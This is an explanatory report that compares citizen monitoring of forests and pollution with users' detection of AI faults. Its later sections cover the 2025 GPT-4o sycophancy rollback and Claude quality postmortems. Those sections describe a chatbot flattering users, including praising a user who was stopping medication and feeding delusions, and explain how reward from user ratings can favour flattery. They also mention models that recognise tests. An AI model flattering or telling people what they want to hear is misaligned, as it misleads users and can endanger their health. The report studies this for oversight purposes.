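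Rainforest Foundation US, a non-profit organization, designed a program to connect satellite alerts with villagers who could check them. Each community chose three monitors, who learned to use a smartphone mapping app. Every month they received the latest alerts, which narrowed down where to look, then checked the sites and recorded any other damage they found. The community then decided whether to intervene itself or call the authorities. In a comparable arrangement for AI, software might flag suspicious answers and send them to a hospital for checking.

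Most of the people clearing the forest were outsiders, but community leaders told the researchers that individual members or families often had undisclosed deals with them. Three of the 39 communities assigned to monitoring never took part. One was heavily involved in logging and was not interested, and the other two were so close to illegal activity that program staff could not reach them safely. Monitors in these three communities might have had a lot to report. The researchers still counted all 39 as monitoring communities, because leaving out the three would have made the groups less comparable.

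| Comparison | Estimated change in tree loss per community (hectares) | 95% confidence interval | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All communities, year one | −8.4 | −19.4 to 2.6 | 0.06 |
| All communities, year two | −3.3 | −13.6 to 7.0 | 0.26 |
| Higher-risk half, year one | −22.0 | −46.3 to 2.3 | 0.04 |

The first-year estimate is a 52% reduction compared with communities without monitoring. This implies that the unmonitored communities lost about 16 hectares each on average, so the confidence interval runs from a reduction larger than the entire loss to an increase of about 16%. All three intervals in the table include zero. The researchers had chosen a one-tailed test in advance, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction, to make an effect easier to detect. Even so, the estimate for all communities did not reach the usual 5% threshold in any month. A conventional two-tailed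 test would roughly double each *p*-value, so the result for the higher-risk half would miss the threshold too.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. The first-year interval implies a standard error of about 5.6 hectares. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 8.4 hectares with a two-tailed test, researchers would need a standard error of about 3 hectares (8.4 divided by 2.8). Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so they would need

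76 × (5.6 / 3)² ≈ 265 communities

Only 122 communities were eligible in the two river basins. The uncertainty is large partly because a few communities lose far more forest than the rest. Most of the apparent benefit came from preventing large clearings in the worst-affected tenth of communities. The lower-risk half had little tree loss to prevent and showed no sign of an effect.

In the second year, monitoring reduced tree loss by only an estimated fifth compared with communities without it. The gap may have narrowed because the comparison group improved, even if monitoring was still working. The Peruvian state ran a campaign against coca growing in the region that year, and Slough and colleagues found tentative evidence that it reduced tree loss in the most threatened communities without monitors. The campaign may also have prevented some of the losses that patrols would otherwise have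 prevented.

### More reports from the same patrols

Peruvian monitors submitted 8,107 reports of damage, with a median of 195 per community and a range of 16 to 699. The monthly count doubled over the first year, although the researchers found no increase in the number of patrols or the distance walked. Payment cannot easily explain the rise, since monitors received the same amount for patrolling once a month however much damage they found. The researchers think monitors learned where to look from both the alerts and experience.

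If that is right, the monitors' sensitivity improved without any extra effort. A count of reports does not prove it, because monitors might also have started recording smaller or more doubtful damage, which would raise the number of reports but lower their precision. A company that receives twice as many complaints about a chatbot faces the same uncertainty, and can resolve it only by checking a sample of the complaints.

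In a survey of 742 households, residents of communities with paid monitors offered members of community patrols less compensation than residents elsewhere did, by 0.27 standard deviations. They also relied less on patrols and assemblies for information about the forest, by 0.33 standard deviations. Both differences were more than twice their standard errors. This side effect of paying monitors was unexpected, as the researchers had predicted that monitoring would make other residents more willing to protect the forest together.

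In monitoring communities, protecting the forest came to seem like the monitors' job. There, 91% of citizens could name at least one monitor, and the share who regarded monitors as the authority over the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Slough and colleagues call this bureaucratization and consider it a possible improvement, since unpaid patrols had suffered from people leaving the work to others. A familiar explanation for such results, that people stop protecting a forest out of duty once someone puts a price on it, fits poorly here because only the monitors were paid. Residents also cared about forest issues as much as people elsewhere did, and there was no sign that they took less part in community assemblies generally.

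That may well be true for three monitors with a map of where to look. It would be a worse trade for AI, where users' main advantage is their variety. If users believed a company's paid testers were handling the problem, they might stop reporting the unusual failures those testers never encounter. The trial in Peru did not test this, but anyone who pays a few monitors should also check whether everyone else reports less.

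### Results across the six countries

Slough and colleagues pooled the trials, which gave them the precision that the Peruvian trial lacked. They found that monitoring reduced the use of resources and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge, all "by modest amounts". The average effect on resource use was smaller than the Peruvian estimate, but statistically distinguishable from zero (*p* < 0.005). If the *p*-value were just under that threshold, the 95% confidence interval would still run from roughly a quarter of the estimate to one and three-quarter times it. According to Purohit, the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. Stewardship, meaning residents' disapproval of harmful behavior and willingness to help protect the resource, rose in Liberia, fell in Peru and did not change consistently overall.

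Monitoring can work on average across forests, wells and polluted water without working in each place. In Costa Rica, water use, water quality and satisfaction improved modestly, but the estimates were imprecise. WUR, the Dutch university of one of the researchers, adds that the program seemed at least as cost-effective at saving groundwater as a local scheme promoting water-efficient technology. UCLA Luskin's *Citizen Monitoring May Help Forest Conservation Globally* reports that people in Liberia learned more about how their land was managed, but deforestation did not decrease. The researchers there suggest that communities may need compensation for the income they lose by leaving trees standing.

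The Ugandan trial had the most troubling result. Monitoring did not measurably reduce overall forest use. Satellite images showed that 0.2% of the monitored area had lost its tree cover by the end of the trial, compared with 0.4% in villages without monitoring, which amounts to about 450 square meters of forest saved per village. But nearby forest that monitors visited less often or not at all, including forest beside neighboring villages, had an extra loss of about 12,600 square meters per village, 28 times the amount saved.

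Those exact figures are uncertain. The saving was only marginally significant, and two villages whose neighbors lost extreme amounts of forest inflated the extra loss. Without those two villages, the extra loss was substantially smaller but still significant at the 10% level. Neighbors may also have done some of the additional cutting. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that at least part of it was displacement, meaning villagers moved their cutting to places where they were less likely to get caught. Monitoring had barely changed what villagers considered acceptable, and the official rules stayed the same. The researchers suggest watching more of the forest or making it harder to predict which parts go unwatched. In Peru, there was no clear displacement, but that estimate was also imprecise.

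AI models that recognize when they are being tested pose a related problem, and ordinary users can help with it because their conversations are not tests.

### Whether the reports were accurate

The trials measured what happened to forests and water, which is weak evidence of whether the monitors' reports were true. Patrols can deter loggers even if the monitors miscount stumps, and accurate reports can fail to protect a forest if no one acts on them or the cutting moves elsewhere. Accuracy has to be tested separately, as in the comparisons between villagers and scientists. The Ugandan team made one such check and found that monitors' reports of cut trees correlated significantly, though imperfectly, with the researchers' measurements on the ground and from satellites.

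In Peru, the researchers judged the program by the same satellite tree-loss data that the monitors received as alerts, and those data do not measure forest degradation. If loggers had responded to the patrols by taking scattered trees instead of clearing whole patches, measured tree loss would have fallen while some of the damage continued.

Deterrence is also the part of these results least likely to carry over to AI. A logger who hears about patrols can decide to stay away, but a chatbot won't give safer medical advice just because its users are alert. The developer might take more care before release if it expects users to catch its mistakes, but that depends on how much those mistakes would hurt the company.

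### Longer programs

Five of the trials ran for 12 or 13 months and China's ran for 15, which is too short to show whether monitoring lasts once payments end. Peru's second year is useful but does not show this either, because the program continued throughout. The Tanzanian scheme that lasted four years without outside help is still better evidence, even though it had no comparison group.

A longer randomized program supported Namibian communities in managing shared grazing land and cattle for four years. *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance* reports large and persistent improvements in eight of thirteen measures of social outcomes and behavior, but none in environmental or economic outcomes. The results show that a community can manage a resource better for years without the resource recovering. Because the program included much more than monitoring,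 the effect of monitoring alone is unknown.

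## Citizens' complaints about pollution

The monitors in those trials had training, a schedule and usually pay, while most people who report pollution have none of these. They notice a smell or a cloud of dust and decide whether to bother calling the authorities. They resemble chatbot users more closely than village patrols do. Two large studies, in China and Texas, followed what happened after people complained.

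### Pressure without detection in China

China requires 24,620 industrial plants, which produce more than three-quarters of its industrial emissions, to run automatic meters that send hourly readings to regulators. Since 2013, local authorities have also had to publish the readings. A third of the firms still broke an emission limit in 2019. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement*, local regulators in theory know about all of these violations. But they have to visit a firm before punishing it, and they can impose a large penalty only after confirming a second violation the following month. Local governments also want the firm to keep producing.

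In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) tested whether complaints would change the regulators' behavior. They randomly assigned one-seventh of the firms to a comparison group, five-sevenths to private appeals and one-seventh to public appeals. For eight months in 2020, graduate students checked the meter readings every day and threw out false alarms, such as readings from meters left running after production had stopped. They kept 5,366 of 12,596 apparent violations, though some of that drop may come from counting several bad days in a row as one violation.

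Volunteers recruited through environmental groups then filed 2,941 appeals. They made private appeals to the local environmental bureau by direct message, website or hotline, or to the firm by telephone. They made public appeals by tagging the bureau in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The private and public appeals used nearly the same wording.

| Outcome, compared with firms that received no appeals | Private appeals | Public appeals |
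|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day (0.94% without appeals) | −24% | −62% |
| Concentration of sulfur dioxide, an air pollutant | Small, not significant | −12.2% |
| Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | Small, not significant | −3.7% |

Firms could respond quickly because nearly all the large ones already owned the equipment they needed and were switching it off to save energy.

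To find out why publicity mattered, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Bureaus were about 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts, and over 60% more likely to document an on-site inspection or audit. The likes and shares contained no new information about the pollution, so better information cannot explain the extra effort. The number of complaints doesn't seem to explain it either, because in the government's records of ordinary complaints, several private ones about the same violation had no more effect than a single one.

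Bureau officials told the researchers that preventing unrest was a key aim of their work, and that several bureau directors had lost their jobs because of protests. In the version published in 2024, Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public appeals shift regulators' attention from economic growth toward avoiding unrest. That motive is specific enough to Chinese local government that the effect may not be the same size in other countries, let alone at a software company.

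In Uganda, some forest cutting seems to have moved to places that monitors visited less. The Chinese team looked for a similar shift by assigning 95% of firms to appeals in some cities and 70% in others. Firms in the comparison group did not pollute measurably more in the cities with more appeals, and sulfur dioxide in the air was about 3.5% lower there, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that public appeals against every polluting firm would cut violations by more than half nationwide. This is probably optimistic, because most posts have no likes, and ten would stand out much less if every post had them.

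The experiment provides little evidence about whether citizens can *find* violations, because the meters had already found them. The complaints people filed unprompted are more informative. During the same eight months, citizens outside the experiment filed 271,859 pollution complaints, but only 5,478 (2%) explicitly concerned violations by the metered firms. Most described a bad smell or dirty water without naming a source. Some of that smell surely came from metered firms, so 2% understates what people noticed, but a regulator cannot easily act on a complaint that doesn't identify the source.

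### What inspectors found in Texas

Complaints in Texas help regulators detect violations. *Environmental citizen complaints* (Colmer, Evans and Shimshack, 2023) analyzes more than 130,000 complaints to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. According to a summary of the study, *Citizen complaints can be a useful early warning system for governments* (2023), the researchers matched complaints from 2003 to 2019 with inspection records for over 23,000 facilities. The regulator investigated fewer than 3% of facilities in a typical month. After a complaint, the likelihood of an investigation rose by nearly 75 percentage points over two months. Investigations linked to complaints were two to four times as likely as others to uncover violations, and those violations were more severe on average.

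That is impressive for untrained people, but most complaint investigations find no violation. According to TCEQ's *Annual Enforcement Report FY 2025*, the agency received 9,198 complaints that year. It did not investigate 30% of them, because they fell outside its jurisdiction or contained too little information. Of the investigations it carried out, 38% cited at least one violation. For air pollution alone, that share may have been lower. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen quotes figures from the Texas study in his testimony to state legislators, *CSSB 471* (2023). In the month after a complaint, the chance of an investigation rose by 51 percentage points and the chance of a formal notice of violation rose by 6, or about one notice for every eight extra investigations.

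None of these figures exactly measures the precision of complaints. The 38% figure is too high in that inspectors sometimes cite a violation unrelated to the complaint, and too low in that they arrive late and can miss real violations. TCEQ required a response within one working day for only 3% of complaints, and gave itself 5 to 30 days for another 64%. Shelley describes a landfill that smelled at night, where inspectors came during the day hundreds of times and found no odor. He was arguing a case, but the problem is real for complaints about anything intermittent, including a chatbot's answers.

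Counting violations may also undervalue routine inspections, since a visit to a plant that nobody complains about may keep the operator careful even if it finds nothing. The Texas advantage is not universal either. *If you see (or smell) something, say something* (Maniloff and Kaffine, 2020) found that inspections of oil and gas wells in Colorado were only as likely to lead to regulatory action when prompted by complaints as when scheduled. Citizens there were good at identifying noise and smells but weaker on technical violations.

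### What complaints miss

Odor is the most common subject of complaints to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, cited in a quarter of them. Companies must separately report unauthorized emissions to the agency, and the largest pollutant in those reports in fiscal 2025 was carbon monoxide, an odorless gas, at 22.9 million pounds.

Complaints also depend on where people live. The Dallas–Fort Worth region produced 22% of all complaints but only 35 of the 2,008 emissions incidents that companies reported. The Midland region, in the West Texas oil fields, had 997 of those incidents. The two counts are not fully comparable, because complaints also cover water and waste, but few people are nearby to report a release that drifts over empty land. Near Lubbock, one company's own audit found 28 releases, totaling 9.6 million pounds, that the company had never reported.

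It is less clear whether complaints draw inspectors away from worse problems. In a preliminary draft of *Citizen complaints, regulator behavior, and air pollution emissions*, Evans and Shimshack found that complaints in Texas led to more inspections of the facility complained about but appeared to reduce inspections of others, with no detectable effect on compliance across the county. In Colorado, Maniloff and Kaffine found that an inspector who handled a complaint did two fewer regular inspections that day. They found no such drop over a month or longer, which suggests that inspectors mostly postponed the visits.

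Even if some diversion is permanent, the Texas results imply that inspectors usually give up a visit with a low chance of finding a violation for one with a higher chance. But those low-chance visits may be the only check on pollution that nobody can see or smell. In *Citizen complaints as environmental indicators*, Dasgupta and Wheeler found this kind of distortion in Chinese provincial data for 1987 to 1993. Complaints reflected exposure to highly visible pollutants and steered a large share of inspections to places where people tended to complain. They judged the resulting allocation of inspections biased from the standpoint of social welfare.

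Some Texas legislators were more worried about baseless complaints. A 2023 bill would have fined people who made three or more complaints in a year that led to no enforcement. Evans told the Texas Tribune (2023) that she would hesitate to support anything that discouraged complaints. The provision that became law, in the Texas Water Code's *Complaint File* section, is milder. It allows the agency not to investigate a complaint if there is no reasonable probability of substantiating it and the person who filed it has made at least five unsubstantiated complaints in the past seven years.

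A resident could soon make five complaints that produce no citation. If each complaint had a 38% chance of producing one, the rate for TCEQ's investigations in 2025, the fifth failure would come after about eight complaints (5 / 0.62). Someone living beside the landfill that smelled only at night could make that many in a week or two. AI companies that consider ignoring users who often complain would face the same difficulty, because they could not tell from their records whether a user was reporting a real fault that is hard to reproduce or making baseless complaints.

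### Who complains

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) estimates how often residents of New York and Chicago report city problems that have occurred. People reported more hazardous problems at substantially higher rates. But in New York, reporting rates were also higher in denser, richer and whiter neighborhoods, and in those with more college graduates. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compares complaints about heat and hot water from New York buildings in similar physical condition. In about a fifth of the buildings, residents complained noticeably more or less than the building's condition would predict, and the differences were related to socioeconomic status, household type and proficiency in English.

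The early Texas draft seems to contradict this, since Evans and Shimshack found that air complaints rose with education but had no association with income or race. But their data averaged rich and poor neighborhoods together within each county, and didn't include how much pollution each resident had experienced. If poorer areas have more pollution but report a smaller share of it, the two effects can cancel and leave no visible association. Colmer and colleagues later found that the regulator responded equally across race and income, but this doesn't resolve the contradiction either, because it concerns only people who had already complained.

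Unequal reporting can produce a badly wrong map of harm. Take two invented neighborhoods, Hillside and Riverside:

| Neighborhood | Harmful releases a year | Share that residents report | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Riverside | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Riverside, with twice the pollution | 200 | 5% | 10 |

When pollution is equal, a map of complaints makes Hillside look four times as bad as Riverside. When Riverside has twice the pollution, the map still makes it look half as bad. Ten years of data would not help, because the ratio would stay the same and only look more convincing. If pollution is equal and inspectors follow the map, they will make four of every five visits to Hillside. People in Riverside will seldom see an inspector and may decide that calling is pointless. A developer that compared complaints about a chatbot in English and in Tagalog could make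 the same mistake.

### Sensors and other corrections

An air sensor takes readings whether or not anyone notices or complains about pollution, but somebody has to buy and install it. PurpleAir sells low-cost sensors to the public and displays their readings on an online map. *Socioeconomic Disparities of Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors in California, 2017–2020* (Sun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2022) compared the sensors' locations with census and pollution data. Sensors were less likely to be present in areas of California with more fine-particle pollution, more socioeconomic vulnerability, or larger Black or Hispanic populations, according to UCI News' *UCI researchers find fewer low-cost air pollution sensors in disadvantaged communities* (2022).

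The locations on the map can also be wrong, because owners enter them and may mask them. The University of Illinois (2026) describes a study that found less masking in neighborhoods with older, richer and better-educated residents. Masking was also less common in neighborhoods with more non-white and Hispanic residents, so disadvantage does not always make a community's data worse. Lin, one of the researchers, partly attributes the lower rate there to environmental activism.

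The California researchers want a campaign to place sensors in disadvantaged communities. This would fill gaps, but Considine, Braun and colleagues (2022) show in *Investigating Use of Low-Cost Sensors to Increase Accuracy and Equity* that adding cheap sensors can make air-quality information better or worse, including for marginalized groups. A faulty sensor on the next street may mislead residents more than an accurate official monitor several miles away.

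Regulators can also make complaining easier. TCEQ added a Spanish version of its complaint form in June 2023, which removes a language barrier but doesn't help people who fear the authorities or expect them to ignore the complaint.

Analysts can instead adjust for unequal reporting statistically, and New York's parks department uses estimated reporting rates in its operational decisions. In the example, dividing Riverside's 5 complaints by its 5% reporting rate gives the true figure of 100 releases. But if analysts wrongly believed the rate was 10%, they would estimate 50. Low reporting also magnifies random variation. A count that averages 5 typically varies by about 2 from year to year, which becomes an error of about 45 releases after the division, compared with about 22 for Hillside. The correction is least certain for the people who report least, and it can't produce an estimate where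 nobody reports at all.

Inspecting some facilities at random would provide information about places where nobody complains, though many visits would find nothing. In the Chinese experiment, volunteers instead took their cases from meter readings, so a firm's chance of attracting a complaint depended on its emissions rather than its neighbors' education or persistence. This works only for plants large enough to have a meter, and only for the pollutants it measures.

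## The ChatGPT update that users found too flattering

A sudden change in a chatbot's manner can be easy to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The flattery violated OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and some of it was dangerous. The common account that users caught what OpenAI had missed is only partly true.

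### From release to rollback

Users began complaining before the late-April update. OpenAI had released another version of GPT-4o in late March, and by 23 April eWeek was describing Reddit threads, some with thousands of upvotes, about how eager ChatGPT was to please. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* quotes a user who called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I’ve ever met" on 18 April. Two of the posts that Dai and colleagues cite as reactions to the update appeared on 18 and 19 April, judging by the timestamps that X encodes in its post numbers.

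OpenAI started releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it prominently, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

Over the weekend, users shared screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. In one, the model encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). In another, it reassured a user who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*). The most alarming reply, to a Reddit user who planned to stop taking medication,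 began "I am so proud of you" (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy*).

Altman admitted on Sunday that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the programmer Simon Willison called "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was more positive about the detailed account that followed on 2 May.

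The first correction came about two days after the full release. That was fast compared with the 5 to 30 days the Texas environmental regulator allows itself to respond to most pollution complaints. OpenAI could move quickly partly because it had an older version ready to restore.

But users had already been complaining for weeks about the older version, which dated from late March. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company kept this version because going back further would have undone gains in math, science and coding. Users had got rid of the sudden increase in flattery, but not the flattery that came before it. A sudden increase is easier to notice than a slight one with each update, because people can compare Friday's answers with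 Wednesday's.

### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI had run several checks on the update, and most of the results were good.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
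| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | Extended conversations, judged by feel | Something seemed slightly off |

The gap in the automated tests is hard to excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch process.

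The trial with users was an A/B test, in which the company gives some people the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. Its result seems to contradict the outcry a few days later. In a post that Nolan quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that people prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side but get annoyed when every answer flatters them.

Another possibility is that the trial and the outcry reflected the views of different people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If only 1% of them hated the update, that was 5 million people, more than enough to produce a weekend of complaints on social media but too few to change the averages in a trial much. OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts what share of users disliked the new version, so the majority may have been indifferent or even pleased. The complaints would still be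 valid, because the behavior broke OpenAI's rules regardless of how many people enjoyed it.

Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, a few experts had identified the fault before the public used this version.

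OpenAI knew that some testers had doubts, weighed them against the good metrics, and launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that users can detect problems that experts cannot. The experts did raise a warning, but it was vaguer and easier to overrule than thousands of public complaints.

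### How ratings taught the model to flatter

Users' ratings also helped cause the fault. In the last stage of training, the model answers many prompts, and reward signals score the answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

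A simplified example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Let *Q* be an answer's score on the main signal, *T* its score from user ratings, and *w* the weight given to ratings:

reward = (1 − *w*) · *Q* + *w* · *T*

Suppose an honest answer has *Q* = 0.8 and *T* = 0.5, and a flattering one has *Q* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.9. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

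| Weight on ratings (*w*) | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favors honesty until the weight passes one-third, after which it favors flattery. This can happen even if no rater wants a sycophantic model, because each rater only has to like one pleasant answer. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If ChatGPT's users rate answers as rarely as Google's developers did, a small minority's tastes influenced the model that everyone received.

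Training a model on user ratings also makes those ratings less useful for detecting faults. A model that has learned to win approval will get more of it, so the company's approval figures would improve as the flattery got worse. Posts on X and Reddit were more informative in April partly because, as far as is known, OpenAI was not rewarding the model for what people wrote there.

It is unclear how much the ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and also cited changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But ratings can hardly explain sycophancy in general, because the March version was already sycophantic before OpenAI added the new signal. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at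 successive stages of training.

### Why the complaints spread

Social media had no procedure for collecting reports about ChatGPT, but Dai and colleagues conjecture that likes, reposts and X's ranking of posts roughly aggregated them. When examples of flattery dominated people's timelines, OpenAI could see both that the problem was widespread and that many people objected to it. They consider this partly luck, because the fault seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and was easy to turn into a funny or infuriating post. Many serious faults affect a small group and are hard to make into interesting posts.

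Rare faults probably get even less attention than their rarity suggests. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who encounter a fault posts about it. Among 500 million users, a fault that affects everyone produces 5,000 posts, and one that affects a thousandth of users produces five. Readers of those five posts are also a thousand times less likely to have seen the fault, so few will reply that it happened to them, and anyone who tries the same prompt will probably get a normal answer. If posts gain visibility mainly because readers recognize the problem, the number of confirmations falls with the square of the share of users affected, in this case by a factor of a million. People also share posts because they are funny, which brings attention to some rare faults, but not to those that most need it.

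During the same weeks, long conversations were also feeding users' delusions, but this problem drew no comparably quick response. Dai and colleagues suggest this was partly because it was harder to fix and partly because people described it in Reddit threads and magazine features, which emphasize individual stories. Such stories are less persuasive as evidence of a pattern.

Viral posts are also poor evidence of how often a problem occurs. Some users deliberately provoked the model into dangerous answers, which Dai and colleagues compare to informal red-teaming. Such a post can reveal a flaw, but it does not show that anyone was harmed. A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages or personal settings that influenced the answer. These limits mattered little in April because people could easily reproduce the flattery themselves and OpenAI could check its own model, but they would matter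 for a fault that is hard to reproduce.

### How users recognize flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines what people do when they suspect a chatbot of flattering them. It draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users of r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The posts date from July to December 2025, so they provide little evidence about the April update itself, but they show how users detect the same kind of fault.

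The simplest sign users noticed was ChatGPT's wording, such as when it called an ordinary question "beautiful" or "phenomenal". Other users tested it. One person running a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported all of them. People also gave the same prompt to other companies' models, compared versions of ChatGPT, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed to suit them.

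These tests are sensible, but all of them except noticing the wording require someone who is already suspicious or knows what a good answer looks like. Memory is also unreliable for comparing versions. One user remembered the April release as objective and said the flattery began after May, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

Users who noticed the flattery often did not report it. Many instead wrote custom instructions asking for criticism, skipped over the compliments, or switched to another chatbot. About 8% of the discussions concerned prompts or instructions meant to reduce sycophancy. These workarounds help only the people who use them, and the developer may never learn why they needed them.

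Users also disagreed about whether sycophancy was a fault. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative sentiment about it and 10% expressed positive sentiment. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation valued the validation, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

The percentages are rough because they come from automatic word counts. The researchers read posts closely to identify themes, but for the counts they searched for 73 keywords, including ones as general as "letter", "press" and "upset", and estimated sentiment from a standard list of positive and negative words. They also caution that Reddit's users tend to be young, Western and comfortable with technology. A bigger limitation for judging reliability is that the sample consists of people who chose to write about the subject, with no ground truth on which of their conversations were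 sycophantic, so it cannot show what share of flattery users notice.

### Whether later models were caught earlier

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavior problems, such as deception or personality issues, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

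OpenAI was using the tests by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's public description of the model and its safety testing, lists less sycophancy among the improvements. According to passages reproduced in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. In October, OpenAI updated the model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

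OpenAI was therefore measuring sycophancy in August, which it had not done in April. It is unclear whether the tests have ever stopped a bad update. The company does not appear to have publicly described any model that it held back for sycophancy, but faults fixed before release would not usually become public. Some users still complain that ChatGPT is as flattering as ever. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reached a different conclusion, but it was based on five tests, too few to settle the question.

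Less obvious flattery may be harder for users to catch. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the concern that training against the forms people recognize could leave the ones they don't, making it less likely that anyone notices. Central measurement is better suited to this problem because it can show how common sycophancy is, which nobody could work out from screenshots. In 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the real conversations it examined, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures Willison later relayed.

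Users do not always push for less flattery. After GPT-5's release, some people complained that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again, and customers can now choose among several personalities. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and shared a link to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

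## User complaints about declining quality in Claude

Outsiders can rarely check a complaint that a model has become worse, because they cannot see what the company changed. Claude is an exception because, after waves of complaints in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic published detailed postmortems of what had gone wrong and when. These come close to ground truth, though they cover only the faults that Anthropic found.

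These were failures of quality, such as broken code and forgetfulness, and neither postmortem describes an injury to anyone. They were probably easier to detect than most harms, because a programmer quickly notices when code stops working, while someone who gets bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the first wave of complaints to three faults in the systems that run Claude. One fault mistakenly sent some requests to servers configured for an upcoming feature that handled much longer texts. Another was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious error.

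The third fault affected how Claude chooses words. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks at random among the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. A patch from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug. Engineers removed the patch in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

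| Fault | Models | Began | Ended | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | First fix 4 September, last 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | Not published |
| Wrong word choices | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) | Not published |

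Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the change.

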